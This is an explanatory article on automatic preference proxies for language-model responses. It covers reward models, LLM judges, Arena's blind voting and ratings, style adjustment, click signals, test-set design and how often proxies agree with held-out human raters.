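# Preference proxy evaluations: using cheap automatic signals to predict which AI responses people prefer

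## What a preference proxy is and what it is used for

A preference proxy is an automatic signal that predicts which of two AI responses people would prefer. Developers of language models use these signals because asking people is slow and expensive. For example, a company that has trained two versions of a chat model may need to decide which one to release. Requests such as "help me word this apology" have no answer key, so the company has to judge the versions by which one its users will like better. It could show people both answers to each of several thousand prompts and count their choices. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) compared nine variants of one small model and three reference models this way in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, which took six days and 12,190 votes. Arena, a company that runs a public website for comparing AI models, reports that its automatic scorer ranks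 a new model in under an hour, which is fast enough for a developer to test every candidate version rather than two finalists.

A preference proxy is useful only if its choices match people's. A human vote is one person's recorded choice between two responses to the same prompt. The simplest test of a proxy is its pairwise agreement, the share of response pairs on which it picks the response the voter picked. The result depends on whose votes are used. If a developer fits a proxy to the votes of twenty hired annotators who like long answers with bullet points, the proxy will learn to favor such answers. It will look accurate on new pairs judged by the same twenty people, but the company's customers may not share that taste. Agreement with held-out raters, people whose votes were not used to fit the proxy, better indicates how well it will predict the public's preferences.

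(The phrase "Preference Proxy Evaluations" is also the title of a benchmark that Frick and colleagues released with their paper. "The PPE benchmark" means that dataset and its metrics, and nothing wider.)

### The families of proxy

Word-overlap scores are the oldest kind of preference proxy. They count the words and phrases a response shares with a human-written reference answer, and early research on automatic summarisation relied on them. They take very little computation, but a good answer scores badly if its wording differs from the reference.

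Surface features are even cruder proxies. The most common is length, which predicts that people will prefer the longer response. Formatting can be used in the same way. When LMSYS (2024), the research group behind the Arena website, began to adjust its ratings for style, it adjusted for answer length and the number of headers, bold passages and list items. Few developers would release a model based on a word count, but the word count is a useful baseline, since an elaborate proxy that cannot beat it has learned very little.

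A reward model is a model, usually built from a language model, that developers train on preference data to give a response a numerical score. It scores each response to a prompt separately, and the response with the higher score is the predicted preference. An LLM judge is a language model that receives the prompt and both responses together and picks the better one. Developers can set up a judge with only a written instruction or train it further on votes.

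The last family of proxies is user behaviour, such as thumbs-up clicks, requests for a second attempt, and whether the user downloads a file or ignores it. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena has ranked AI agents since June 2026 on signals that include downloads, retries and expressions of disapproval. These signals require no labelling, but they are available only once people are using the model, and a click usually applies to a single response shown alone. Using clicks to predict which of two responses people prefer therefore requires assuming that the response with more approval would also have won a direct comparison.

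### How Arena collects blind votes

Much of the human data that researchers use to check proxies comes from one website, Arena. It opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at UC Berkeley, later became LMArena, and has been called Arena since January 2026.

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types any prompt, and the site shows answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor votes for one answer, presses "tie" or "both are bad", or keeps chatting until one model seems better. The names appear only after the vote. The site asks for a comparison instead of a mark out of ten because, as Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena*, strangers share no grading standard and don't need one to choose between two answers. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast with the names in view do not count towards the rankings. If they did, a model could win votes because of its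 famous name rather than its answer.

Arena also discards some of its data. A classifier finds conversations in which the visitor tried to make a model reveal its identity, which account for less than 4% of votes. Another filter thins out prompts that many visitors repeat and removes about 10%. Since September 2025, a third filter has dropped users whose voting looks statistically arbitrary.

A larger change came in March 2026, when the site began converting a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into blind battles. It started counting those votes in May. The new battles had longer and harder prompts, but Arena found two biases in the votes. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage when a model from the same company had written the earlier turns of the conversation. Arena now estimates both effects and subtracts them when it computes ratings on its text leaderboard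 and several others. A proxy trained on the raw votes will learn these biases along with the preferences unless its developers make similar corrections.

Chiang and colleagues counted about 240,000 Arena votes from some 90,000 users by January 2024, with 77% of the conversations in English. On 22 November 2026, Arena's text leaderboard used 9,241,799 votes and covered 427 models. The voters are volunteers who choose what to ask, and they don't have to check whether the answer they like is true. Their votes are good evidence of what such visitors prefer when they read an answer, but a hospital or a law firm may want something different from the same model.

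### From votes to ratings

A pile of votes does not yet rank anything, because most models have met only some of the others. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, fills the gap. It gives each model a single strength score and assumes that the chance of one model beating another depends only on the difference between their scores. Arena reports the scores on a scale borrowed from chess. If model A has rating a and model B has rating b, then

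P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

*Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) reproduces Arena's own notebook code, which uses the constants 10 and 400. If A is rated 100 points above B, the exponent is −100/400, or −0.25. Ten to the power −0.25 is about 0.56, and 1/(1 + 0.56) is about 0.64, so the formula predicts that A wins about 64% of the time. In December 2023, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1 were 99 points apart, at 1217 and 1118.

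In the method that LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes, a tie counts as half a win and half a loss. If a fifth of the votes between A and B were ties, a 64% score would mean that A won 54% of votes outright and lost 26%. The 64% figure also assumes a formula with base 10, which matters to anyone recomputing it. Statisticians usually use e instead of 10, and a later technical post from Arena describes the published ratings as the fitted coefficients multiplied by 400, plus 1000. Applying that conversion to coefficients from the e version would make a 100-point gap correspond to a score of only 56%.

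The ratings are the set of scores that makes the recorded votes most probable. Arena first used the Elo system from chess, which updates both players' ratings after every game and so gives recent games more weight. That suits chess players, who can improve with practice, but a fixed model does not change. LMSYS found that the ratings fluctuated without good reason, so in December 2023 it switched to fitting all votes at once, regardless of their order.

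Because each model has a single score, the formula can predict the result between two models that have never been compared. If A scores 100 points above B and B scores 100 above C, the formula gives A a 76% chance of beating C. A single score cannot represent a cycle in which people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, or a model that wins on code and loses on poetry, because it averages over such patterns.

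The formula also shows why human comparison needs so many votes when developers most need it, since two versions of the same company's model are likely to be close. In a direct match, about fifty votes would distinguish a 100-point gap from chance. The top two models on Arena's text leaderboard in late November 2026 were 7 points apart, which means a win probability of 51%, and it would take roughly 9,500 direct votes for the usual 95% margin of error to exclude an even match. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the site's policy as of April 2026, sets a minimum of 1,000 votes before a model appears on the leaderboard, which is enough to place a model roughly but far too few to separate closely matched models.

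### Four uses

Developers use preference proxies in four ways. They predict which of two responses people would prefer, for example to label a dataset of responses without paying annotators. They rank models, for example to compare two versions of the same model. They pick the best of several responses to one prompt. They also train models to produce responses that the proxy scores higher.

In best-of-n, the model writes n responses, the proxy scores all of them, and the user sees only the top one. The model doesn't change. Reward models suit best-of-n better than LLM judges, because a reward model scores each response separately, while a judge that compares two at a time needs many calls to pick the best of 32 responses.

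Training on preferences usually means reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the standard form, developers fit a reward model to human votes, then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes these adjustments in a loop. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, a small update makes the high-scoring ones more likely, and the updated model writes the next batch. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead uses a fixed set of prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response, and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. This difference matters for proxies because under PPO the model keeps producing new kinds of response for the reward model to score, including kinds that no human voter saw. The labels for DPO can come from people or from a proxy. Frick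 and colleagues used a reward model to score 16 responses to each prompt, then labelled the top one as preferred and a randomly chosen one as rejected.

Researchers use KL divergence to measure how far such a process has moved a model from where it began. Each response that the new model writes has a probability under the new model and a probability under the old one. KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of the first to the second. If nothing has changed, every ratio is 1 and the divergence is 0. Suppose a model used to answer with a bulleted list half the time and now does so 90% of the time. For that habit alone, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. KL divergence measures only the size of a change, so the figure would be the same whether readers loved or hated the lists. Best-of-n also shifts the responses that users see, and the shift grows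 with n. According to Frick and colleagues, sampling 32 responses per prompt moves the output about as far as PPO training typically does.

A proxy that works well for one of these uses may work badly for another. Suppose people prefer model A to model B on 60% of prompts, and a proxy agrees with them on 65% of pairs, whichever model they chose. The proxy will then pick A 53% of the time (0.6 × 0.65 + 0.4 × 0.35). This understates the gap but gives the right winner, and with enough prompts the proxy's many errors on single pairs cancel out. Now suppose B writes longer answers and a second proxy favors length, so that it agrees with people on 80% of the pairs where they chose B but only 55% of those where they chose A. Overall agreement is still 65%, but this proxy picks A only 41% of the time, so a developer who relied on it would release the wrong model.

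A proxy needs different strengths for selection and training than for its other uses. All n responses in a best-of-n sample come from the same model, so recognising the style of strong models does not help a proxy choose between them. Picking the highest score also favours the proxy's errors, since the top response out of 32 may be the one it overrates most rather than the best one. Training repeats this search over thousands of updates. In the experiment by Frick and colleagues, a reward model's accuracy in reproducing the human ranking of 20 existing models was almost unrelated to how much people liked the model that was then trained with it using DPO. Pairwise agreement was the better predictor, but the experiment compared only nine reward models, so the result is suggestive at most.

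## How proxies are fitted to human preference data

A developer fits a preference proxy by adjusting it until its choices match a set of recorded human votes. For a reward model, the developer adjusts the weights of a whole neural network. For an LLM judge, the developer may adjust only the wording of an instruction. A proxy built on surface features can have as few as four coefficients to adjust.

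### Reward models

A developer usually builds a reward model from a finished language model, which reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every possible next token. The developer replaces the output layer with a much smaller one that converts the network's internal state at the last token of the response into a single number, the score r. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives this as the most common design.

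The Bradley–Terry formula turns two scores into a prediction. It now applies to single responses instead of whole models, and uses base e:

P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training reduces the following loss, averaged over all the votes:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

If a voter chose a response that the model scores at 1.2 over one that it scores at 0.7, the difference is 0.5, so the model gave this vote a probability of σ(0.5), or 0.62, and the loss is −log 0.62, or 0.47. Training pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down equally, because the slope of the loss has a magnitude of 1 − 0.62 = 0.38 for each. If the next step brings the scores to 1.3 and 0.6, the probability rises to 0.67 and the loss falls to 0.40. If the voter had picked the other response, the loss would have been 0.97, and training would have pushed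 the scores in the opposite directions, with a slope of magnitude 0.62. Each step changes the network's weights, which also shifts the scores of similar responses to other prompts, so the model learns to score responses that nobody voted on.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.7 give the same prediction as scores of 1.2 and 0.7. Because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, adding 5 to the score of every response to one prompt and subtracting 5 from the score of every response to another would not change the loss. A poem that scores 3 is therefore not necessarily better than a tax explanation that scores 1. Developers can use the scores to pick the best of several responses to one prompt, but the votes provide no basis for a rule such as "show nothing that scores below zero".

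Some annotators rank several responses at once, which produces many pairs from one prompt. According to the textbook, annotators for OpenAI's InstructGPT project ranked between 4 and 9 responses, and a ranking of 9 contains 36 pairs. When developers shuffled those pairs into the dataset as if they were unrelated, the reward model overfitted, meaning that it memorised its training data and did worse on new cases. Averaging all the pairs from one prompt within the same training step reduced the problem. The textbook also reports that developers usually make only one pass through the data to avoid overfitting, though *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found that further passes can help.

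### Ties, strengths of preference and wrong labels

The basic loss can't use ties, since it needs one chosen and one rejected response. Many developers drop tied votes, and Frick and colleagues leave them out when they compute pairwise agreement. But a tie is evidence that two scores should be close, and a model trained without ties can make large errors on such pairs. *Reward Lightning* (2026), which trains a reward model for generated video, reports that the basic loss often produces sizeable score gaps between responses that people judged equal.

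The alternative is to give ties a probability of their own. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) describes two statistical models that do so, one of them by Roger Davidson from 1970. If v = e^r is the strength of a response, Davidson's model gives

P(tie) = ν√(v_A v_B) / (v_A + v_B + ν√(v_A v_B))

where ν sets how readily people declare ties. With ν = 1, two responses with equal scores tie a third of the time, and a gap of 3 cuts that to 18%. The evidence that this helps was thin at first. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) reported benefits but had no dataset in which people had actually marked ties. Malik and colleagues test for the same weakness with questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model should score every correct color above every wrong answer, and by more than the correct colors differ among themselves.

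Annotators may also say how much better one response is. Llama 2's developers used this by subtracting a margin m from the score difference inside the loss, with a larger m for a stronger preference. This can produce a high loss even when the model ranks a pair correctly by a wide gap. If the model scores the better response 3 points higher and m is 3, the loss is 0.69, the same as the ordinary loss when both responses score equally. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) favours multiplying the ordinary loss by the preference strength instead, which gives 0.15 in the same case with a strength of 3. Multiplying also puts less weight on slight preferences, where annotators make more mistakes. According to the textbook, Llama 3's developers dropped the margin because it helped less as they scaled up.

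Both methods require the developer to decide in advance how much "slightly better" should count. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let the model learn this instead. Their loss has adjustable thresholds for the difference between two responses' scores, so that a gap beyond one threshold counts as "slightly better" and a gap beyond the next counts as "better". They trained three base models on two datasets with seven-step ratings and tested them on two benchmarks. Their main version had the highest average in 7 of the 12 comparisons, which makes it a reasonable default but not a clear winner. It also made milder mistakes. On one benchmark, its average score gap on wrongly ranked pairs was 0.5, compared with 3.8 for the plain loss. Part of that drop may be because the method keeps its thresholds, and therefore its scores, within a small range.

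Labeling errors do less harm than one might expect if they are random, because they shrink the differences between fitted scores but preserve their order. Suppose 20% of votes are accidentally recorded for the wrong response. On a pair where everyone prefers A, only 80% of the recorded votes go to A, so the best-fitting score difference is log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4, when it should be very large. Afsharrad and colleagues replaced a quarter of their training labels with random ones and saw no loss of performance, and the model still learned something useful when they replaced half.

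Real errors are not random in this way: people disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts, and a tired annotator may choose the longer answer because it looks thorough. A reward model trained on many such votes will learn to favor length, and more votes of the same kind won't correct it. The share of wrong labels is hard to estimate. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) gives error rates for three public preference datasets: 3.6% for HelpSteer, 39% for HH-RLHF and 48% for SHP. A 48% error rate would make SHP's labels barely better than coin flips, so many of the supposed errors are probably differences of taste.

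### LLM judges

The textbook reprints a well-known prompt for an LLM judge from MT-Bench, a 2023 chat benchmark. The judge must compare two answers for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, ignoring their order, their length and the assistants' names. It must then write a short explanation, followed by a code for A, B or a tie. The user's question and the two answers follow the instructions, with markers showing where each begins and ends. A program reads the code and discards the rest. Other judge prompts omit the tie, add an "unclear" option or use a graded scale that separates narrow wins from large ones. Developers often set the sampling temperature to zero so that the same pair tends to get the same verdict.

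A judge model's accuracy depends a good deal on its prompt. Frick and colleagues gave several judges pairs of one correct and one incorrect response, using prompts from two automatic benchmarks. Claude 3.5 picked the correct response 68% of the time with one prompt and 59% with the other, and on competition mathematics problems 86% and 63%. These pairs test correctness rather than taste, but they show that a full description of a proxy must include the judge's prompt as well as the model.

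Telling a model judge to ignore the order of the answers does not remove the effect of order. Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *LLMAdBench*. They inserted the same advertisement at four different places in the AI's answer in each of 258 conversations, and asked people which version of each pair they preferred. Eight large models then judged the same pairs twice, with the versions swapped the second time. A consistent judge would prefer the same version both times, or call a tie both times. On average the judges were inconsistent on 31% of comparisons, and the best of them was inconsistent on 24%. These were close calls because the versions differed only in where the advertisement appeared, so judges should be more consistent when one answer is plainly better.

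The usual remedy for position bias is to run every comparison in both orders. If the judge picks A both times, A wins. If its choice changes with the order, the developer records a tie or gives each response half a win. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), which has a judge compare websites that AI models built, averages the judge's agreement with people over the two passes, so a judge that always chose the first website would score 50%. Swapping doubles the cost, and the developer still learns nothing about which response is better when the two verdicts conflict.

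Developers also combine several judges. If three judges are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right 78% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the vote is still right 70% of the time but takes three times as many judgments. Ai and colleagues' eight judges shared some of their errors. They often disagreed, yet nearly all of them preferred the advertisement at the end of the answer, whether or not it carried a "sponsored" label. Human readers preferred it there only when it was labeled, and otherwise preferred it late in the body of the answer. Because most of the judges shared this error about unlabeled advertisements, a majority vote could not correct it.

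### Training judges on votes

In the same study, Ai and colleagues used DPO to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on part of their human votes. For a judge trained this way, the "preferred response" is the verdict that matches the person's, and the "rejected response" is one that doesn't. The model had to predict A, B or a tie, so guessing would be right about a third of the time. On unlabelled advertisements, training raised its accuracy from 37% to 56%, while the best of the eight large models reached 50%. On labelled ones, its accuracy rose from 40% to 51%, while the best large model reached 48%. The small model also beat the majority vote in both conditions. The gain may be larger here than elsewhere, because few models will have learned from their general training where readers tolerate advertisements. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* notes that a prompted judge needs no data, but a reward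 model trained on enough votes from the task at hand can be both more accurate and cheaper to run.

Votes can also improve a judge without retraining it. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) studied 64 open models and used human labels to train a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. The probe often recovered the right preference when the model's written verdict was wrong. The improvement was largest on datasets where surface features alone predicted the human label well (a rank correlation of 0.90). Part of the probe's success may come from features such as length that the judge's activations encode but its verdicts don't use in the way people do.

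Many recent judges write out their reasoning before giving a verdict on a pair of responses. They are usually trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 if not. Training makes the texts that earned 1 more likely. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, point out a weakness of this method on matters of taste. The reward applies equally to every word, so a judge that reaches the right verdict for a bad reason still gets the full reward. If an annotator preferred a story because its details were plausible, and the judge chose the same story for its originality, training strengthens the wrong criterion.

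Hong and colleagues train judges using the one or two sentences in which annotators explained their choices. During training, one copy of the model, the teacher, is given the explanation. Another copy, the student, is not, and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each next word. For example, when an annotator had written that an answer "correctly includes" something, the teacher put 97% of its probability on naming correctness as the criterion. The student generalised better when training left out the positions where the explanation most concentrated the teacher's probability on a single word, perhaps because the student was otherwise memorising phrases. On subjective categories, the resulting judges beat those trained on verdicts alone by 2 to 9 percentage points. However, part of the testing used RM-Bench, which Malik and colleagues class as a test of correctness rather than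 of agreement with people.

A judge reported to be 90% accurate may have learned from another model's labels rather than people's. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), the labels come from gpt-oss-120b, a larger open model that serves as the "gold standard" for both training and testing. This keeps the experiment well controlled, but high agreement means that one language model has learned to imitate another. Where the larger model's preferences differ from people's, the smaller model learns those differences, and the test cannot detect them.

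### Surface features and style control

Length and formatting can predict votes through an ordinary regression. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adds them to the Bradley–Terry model that produces Arena's ratings:

log-odds that A beats B = (β_A − β_B) + γ₁z_length + γ₂z_lists + γ₃z_headers + γ₄z_bold

Here β is the strength of each model, each z measures how the two answers differ on one feature, and each γ is the weight of that feature. The regression estimates the β and γ values together. The full formula predicts votes, and the β values alone give the style-controlled ranking, which has been the default view on Arena's leaderboard since May 2025.

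For each feature, the regression starts from the difference between the two answers' values divided by their sum. If A's answer has 600 tokens and B's has 300, the length difference is (600 − 300)/(600 + 300), or 1/3. Answers of 40 and 20 tokens also give 1/3, while answers of 520 and 500 give only 0.02. This fits the intuition that twenty extra tokens matter more in a short answer. LMSYS then normalises the result. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which follows Arena's method and fits the coefficients to its own votes, does this by standardising each feature over all the battles, so that a value of 1 means one standard deviation.

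LMSYS's coefficients in 2024 were 0.249 for length, 0.031 for list items, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. To continue the example, suppose the average length difference across all battles is zero and the standard deviation is 1/3. A's answer then has a z_length of 1, which adds 0.249 to the log-odds. If the two models are equally strong and the formatting is the same, A's chance of winning is σ(0.249), or 56%. Being twice as long helps A about as much as 43 extra rating points would. One standard deviation more list items would help about as much as 5 points.

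The small formatting coefficients need careful interpretation because long answers tend to contain more lists and headers. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111 because it now included some of the effect of length. Small coefficients can still affect rankings when ratings are close. Controlling for length alone moved Claude 3 Opus from 16th place to 14th, and also controlling for the three formatting features moved it to 10th.

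The adjustment assumes that style has the same effect everywhere. It uses one length coefficient for requests for bedtime stories and requests for phone numbers, and for voters who like detail and voters who don't. It also assumes that nothing missing from the regression affects both length and the vote, and quality is an obvious candidate. Suppose two models often meet on mathematics questions, and each sometimes writes out the steps and sometimes gives only the result. Voters prefer the answers with steps because they can follow them. Those answers are longer, so the regression attributes the wins to length, and the adjustment then discounts them for any model that regularly shows its work. LMSYS raises this objection with almost the same example, and says that randomised trials would be needed to settle it. The problem also affects a later version of the method, LMArena's *Does Sentiment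 Matter Too?*, which added the number of emojis and the emotional tone of the answer to the list of features. Arena acknowledges that a positive tone may go along with a better answer.

Whether to adjust for length and formatting depends on the purpose. A developer who wants to predict which of two answers a visitor will choose should not adjust for length, because it helps predict the choice, whatever the reason. Adjusted ratings estimate which model would win if both answers had the same length and formatting. They help identify models that win by padding their answers, but users rarely see two answers matched in this way.

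### Clicks and reactions

Reactions need a different loss, because a user normally sees one response rather than two. The developer can train a model to predict whether a response will get a thumbs-up. If the model gives the response a score r, the predicted probability is σ(r), and the loss is −log σ(r) if the user gave a thumbs-up and −log(1 − σ(r)) if not. Meta used labels of this general kind when it trained a model to predict "love" reactions. Unlike the pairwise loss, this one gives the score an absolute meaning. If 2% of responses get a thumbs-up, a typical response will score about −3.9, since σ(−3.9) is about 0.02. To compare two responses to the same prompt, the developer compares their predicted probabilities of a thumbs-up.

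Retries provide something closer to a pairwise comparison. When a user asks for a second response and continues the conversation from it, the developer can record the second response as chosen and the first as rejected. But the user may have liked the first response and wanted another option, and retry data leaves out most users who were satisfied with the first response because they never asked for another.

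The larger difficulty is that few people react, and those who do are not a random sample. Imagine that a company shows a chatty answer to 1,000 people and a plain answer to 1,000 similar people. In each group, 50 people press thumbs-up on every answer they like, and 60% of them like the chatty answer while 40% like the plain one. Of the other 950, 40% like the chatty answer and 60% like the plain one, but they click on only 1% of the answers they like. The chatty answer then gets about 34 clicks and the plain one about 26, although 59% of people like the plain answer and only 41% like the chatty one. A model trained on these clicks would learn the preference of the 5% of users who click most. Collecting more clicks in the same way would reduce random error but not this bias. The company could give more weight to clicks from people who rarely click, if it knew how rarely they do, but weighting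 can't account for people who never click.

Even a representative set of clicks may measure something other than preference. Ai and colleagues asked annotators which advertisement they would be most likely to click if they had to choose one. When the advertisements had no label, annotators liked the answer best with the advertisement late in the text, but said they would be most likely to click one at the very end. With a "sponsored" label, the end was the best place for both. Annotators were stating intentions under a forced choice, not actually clicking, so the results show only that the placement people like best can differ from the one they say they would click.

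### What the test set holds out

A proxy looks more accurate on the votes it was fitted to than on new ones, so developers keep some votes aside for testing. The meaning of the test result depends on how they divide the data.

| Held out for testing | What the proxy may already know |
|---|---|
| Random pairs | Other responses to the same prompt, the voters' tastes and the models' styles |
| Whole prompts | The voters' tastes and the models' styles |
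| People | The models' styles, and often similar prompts |
| Models | The voters' tastes, and often similar prompts |
| Later dates | Anything that has not changed since |

Dividing judgments at random between the training and test sets makes the test easiest. In Ai and colleagues' data, each conversation produced 72 human judgments: six pairs of positions, with and without a label, on six questions. A random split would have put nearly every test conversation in the training set too, and the judge could have memorized that people disliked a particular advertisement near the top. The researchers therefore kept all the judgments about one conversation in the same set. They did not divide the data by annotator, so the same people may have supplied judgments for both sets, and the 56% figure is weak evidence of how well the judge would predict strangers' preferences.

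Holding out prompts also matters across datasets, because a reward model may have trained on questions that later appear in a benchmark. Malik and colleagues built a new benchmark with about 70% of its prompts taken from unpublished conversations with real users, and checked the prompts for overlap with twenty common benchmarks. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench. The new benchmark also has harder subjects and mostly requires picking the best of four responses instead of two, so unfamiliar prompts don't explain the whole drop.

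To test a proxy on held-out raters, a developer must put all of each person's votes in either the training set or the test set. Arena users write their own prompts, so someone who votes often may ask about the same few subjects in the same style, and a proxy can learn which responses tend to win on such prompts even though it never sees who voted. The PPE benchmark spreads its 16,038 pairs over 6,120 voters, an average of fewer than three each, so no single person's taste dominates. Almost none of these voters will have contributed to the training data of a proxy fitted to hired annotators' judgments, but some may have contributed to that of a proxy fitted to earlier Arena votes. The public contests in predicting Arena votes scored entries on hidden pairs, but this does not by itself guarantee that the voters were absent from the training data.

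Keeping some models' answers out of the training data helps show whether a proxy has learned to judge answers or only to recognise which model wrote them. If one strong model opens all its answers with a bold summary, a proxy can do well by choosing bold summaries, until a weaker model starts using them too. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) trained judges on responses from one generation of models and tested them on responses from older and newer ones. Most judges performed well on the older models' responses but worse on the newer ones. The study used reasoning problems rather than human votes, but the same weakness in a preference proxy would matter because developers most need to compare newer models.

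Testing a proxy on later votes comes closest to how a developer will use it, because those votes combine new models, new prompts, new visitors and any change in taste. Frick and colleagues note that fresh Arena votes can replace the PPE benchmark's data at any time, which would also largely remove pairs that reward models have already trained on. If the proxy agrees less with the later votes, the developer can't tell why from that result alone. Collecting new votes on answers from the old models can narrow down the cause. If the proxy still predicts those votes well, the new models are the more likely cause, and the proxy needs training pairs that include their answers.

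## How often proxies agree with held-out raters

### The ceiling on agreement

Suppose 75% of raters prefer the same response in every pair. A proxy that always picks the majority's choice will agree with a randomly chosen rater 75% of the time. No proxy can do better without knowing who is rating, because the responses contain no information about which raters will disagree with the majority.

Two people agree with each other less often. They both choose A with probability 0.75 × 0.75, or 56.25%, and both choose B with probability 0.25 × 0.25, or 6.25%, which makes 62.5% in total. If a share p of people prefer the more popular response, then

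best possible agreement for a proxy = p

agreement between two people = p² + (1 − p)²

A proxy can agree with people more often than they agree with one another, even if it doesn't measure quality any better than they do. This can happen if the proxy always predicts the majority's choice, because any one person will sometimes be in the minority.

People disagree more about some pairs than others. If they are unanimous on half the pairs and evenly split on the other half, the ceiling is again 75%, but two people now also agree 75% of the time. So if two people agree at rate h, we know only that the ceiling is between h and (1 + √(2h − 1))/2. For h = 62.5%, the range is 62.5% to 75%.

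Most vote datasets have one vote per pair, so researchers cannot calculate even this range. An early exception was MT-Bench, which had several votes on the same pairs. In results reported in 2023, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of pairs and the experts agreed with one another on 81%, leaving out ties. The ceiling was somewhere between 81% and 89%, so GPT-4 may have had room to improve even though its figure was higher than the experts'. The six models tested ranged from GPT-4 down to the much weaker LLaMA-13B, and many pairs had an obvious winner. Counting ties as a third verdict lowered the two figures to 66% and 63%.

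### Predicting Arena votes

The PPE benchmark is harder because Frick and colleagues chose 20 popular, strong models, most of which would give a decent answer to an ordinary request. Its 16,038 votes cover prompts in more than 121 languages. The results below are from 2024 and exclude ties.

| Proxy | All votes | Mathematics prompts | Shorter response won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of LLM judges | 68.6% | 73.6% | 55.3% |
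| GPT-4o as judge | 67.7% | 72.6% | 52.7% |
| Athene-RM-70B (reward model) | 66.6% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| Starling-RM-34B (reward model) | 62.9% | 63.9% | 39.2% |
| Always the longer response | 59.8% | 57.5% | 6.1% |
| Nemotron-4-340B (reward model) | 59.3% | 61.6% | 62.7% |

The ensemble's score of 68.6% would mean that it sided with the majority on 87% of pairs if voters split 75 to 25 on every pair, but on only 73% if they split 90 to 10. The benchmark has one vote per pair, so its data can't show which split is closer to the real one. The ensemble beat its best single judge by less than a point, which we would expect if the judges share most of their mistakes. Athene-RM-70B was the best reward model, and several of the people who created the benchmark had also helped build it.

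Choosing the longer response is a strong baseline here. Five of the 13 reward models did worse, including Nemotron, which has 340 billion parameters. The last column shows how much the other proxies rely on length or on features that correlate with it. When the shorter response won, GPT-4o was barely better than chance, and Starling was much worse. Some drop is unavoidable, since this column contains only pairs where length, usually a helpful cue, was misleading. Nemotron did best on these pairs but poorly overall, so it probably gave length too little weight to match these voters' preferences.

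Agreement was highest on mathematics prompts, where a wrong answer gives most voters the same reason to reject it. The same proxies reproduced the ranking of the 20 models much better than they predicted individual votes, for reasons given in the next section.

Outsiders have competed to predict Arena votes too. In May 2024, LMSYS (2024) and Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, offered $100,000 in prizes. Entrants could train on more than 55,000 conversations with over 70 models, and Kaggle tested their entries on a hidden set of 25,000. Each entry gave probabilities for a win by A, a win by B and a tie. Kaggle scored it by log loss, the average negative log of the probability it gave to the actual result. A follow-up contest, the WSDM Cup of 2025, used votes in many languages and scored entries by the number of correct predictions.

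Log loss depends on how well a proxy predicts disagreement among people, which pairwise agreement does not measure. Suppose 75% of voters prefer response A to response B in every pair, and ties are impossible. A proxy that gives A a 75% chance of winning has an average log loss of 0.56, while one that gives A a 99% chance has a loss of 1.16. Both match voters' choices 75% of the time, but only the first would show a developer that a quarter of users will prefer B.

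### Simple features against language models

*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) compared LLM judges with logistic regression on questions that need an answer of several sentences, using a sample of 5,074 from the 1.3 million preference pairs it assembled. The regression combined nine scores for each answer, such as coherence, completeness and grammar, and picked the preferred answer 68.3% of the time. GPT-4o picked it 69.4% of the time, or 69.8% when its prompt defined the nine qualities. The test set had at most about 1,400 pairs, so each figure has a margin of error of at least 2.4 points, and the experiment found no clear difference between the methods.

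The regression is simple, but language models produce six of its nine input scores, which takes several model calls per answer. This weakens the result as evidence for simple proxies. The result still suggests that a weighted sum of a few qualities predicts these preferences about as well as an open-ended verdict. Coherence (0.59) and completeness (0.41) had the largest weights. Relevance had a weight of −0.31, which doesn't necessarily mean that readers dislike relevant answers. When several scores overlap, a regression can give one of them a negative weight to offset the others.

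The labels also differ from Arena votes because most of them combine the votes of many readers. About 70% of the sample comes from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where the "preferred" answer is one that was posted later than its rival but still earned a higher score. If 75% of readers prefer A and a hundred of them vote, A will almost always win, so a proxy that always picked the majority's favorite could agree with nearly 100% of such labels. Agreement of 69% so leaves more room for improvement than it would on single votes, unless the scores depend heavily on things other than the text, such as who happened to see each answer.

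In this test too, GPT-4o tended to err towards longer answers. It disagreed with the human label on 419 pairs and picked the longer answer in 248 of them. Its accuracy fell by about 10% when Jahan and colleagues altered a few characters in important words, but by under 3% when they substituted synonyms. They kept the original labels, though, and real readers might also have thought less of a misspelled answer.

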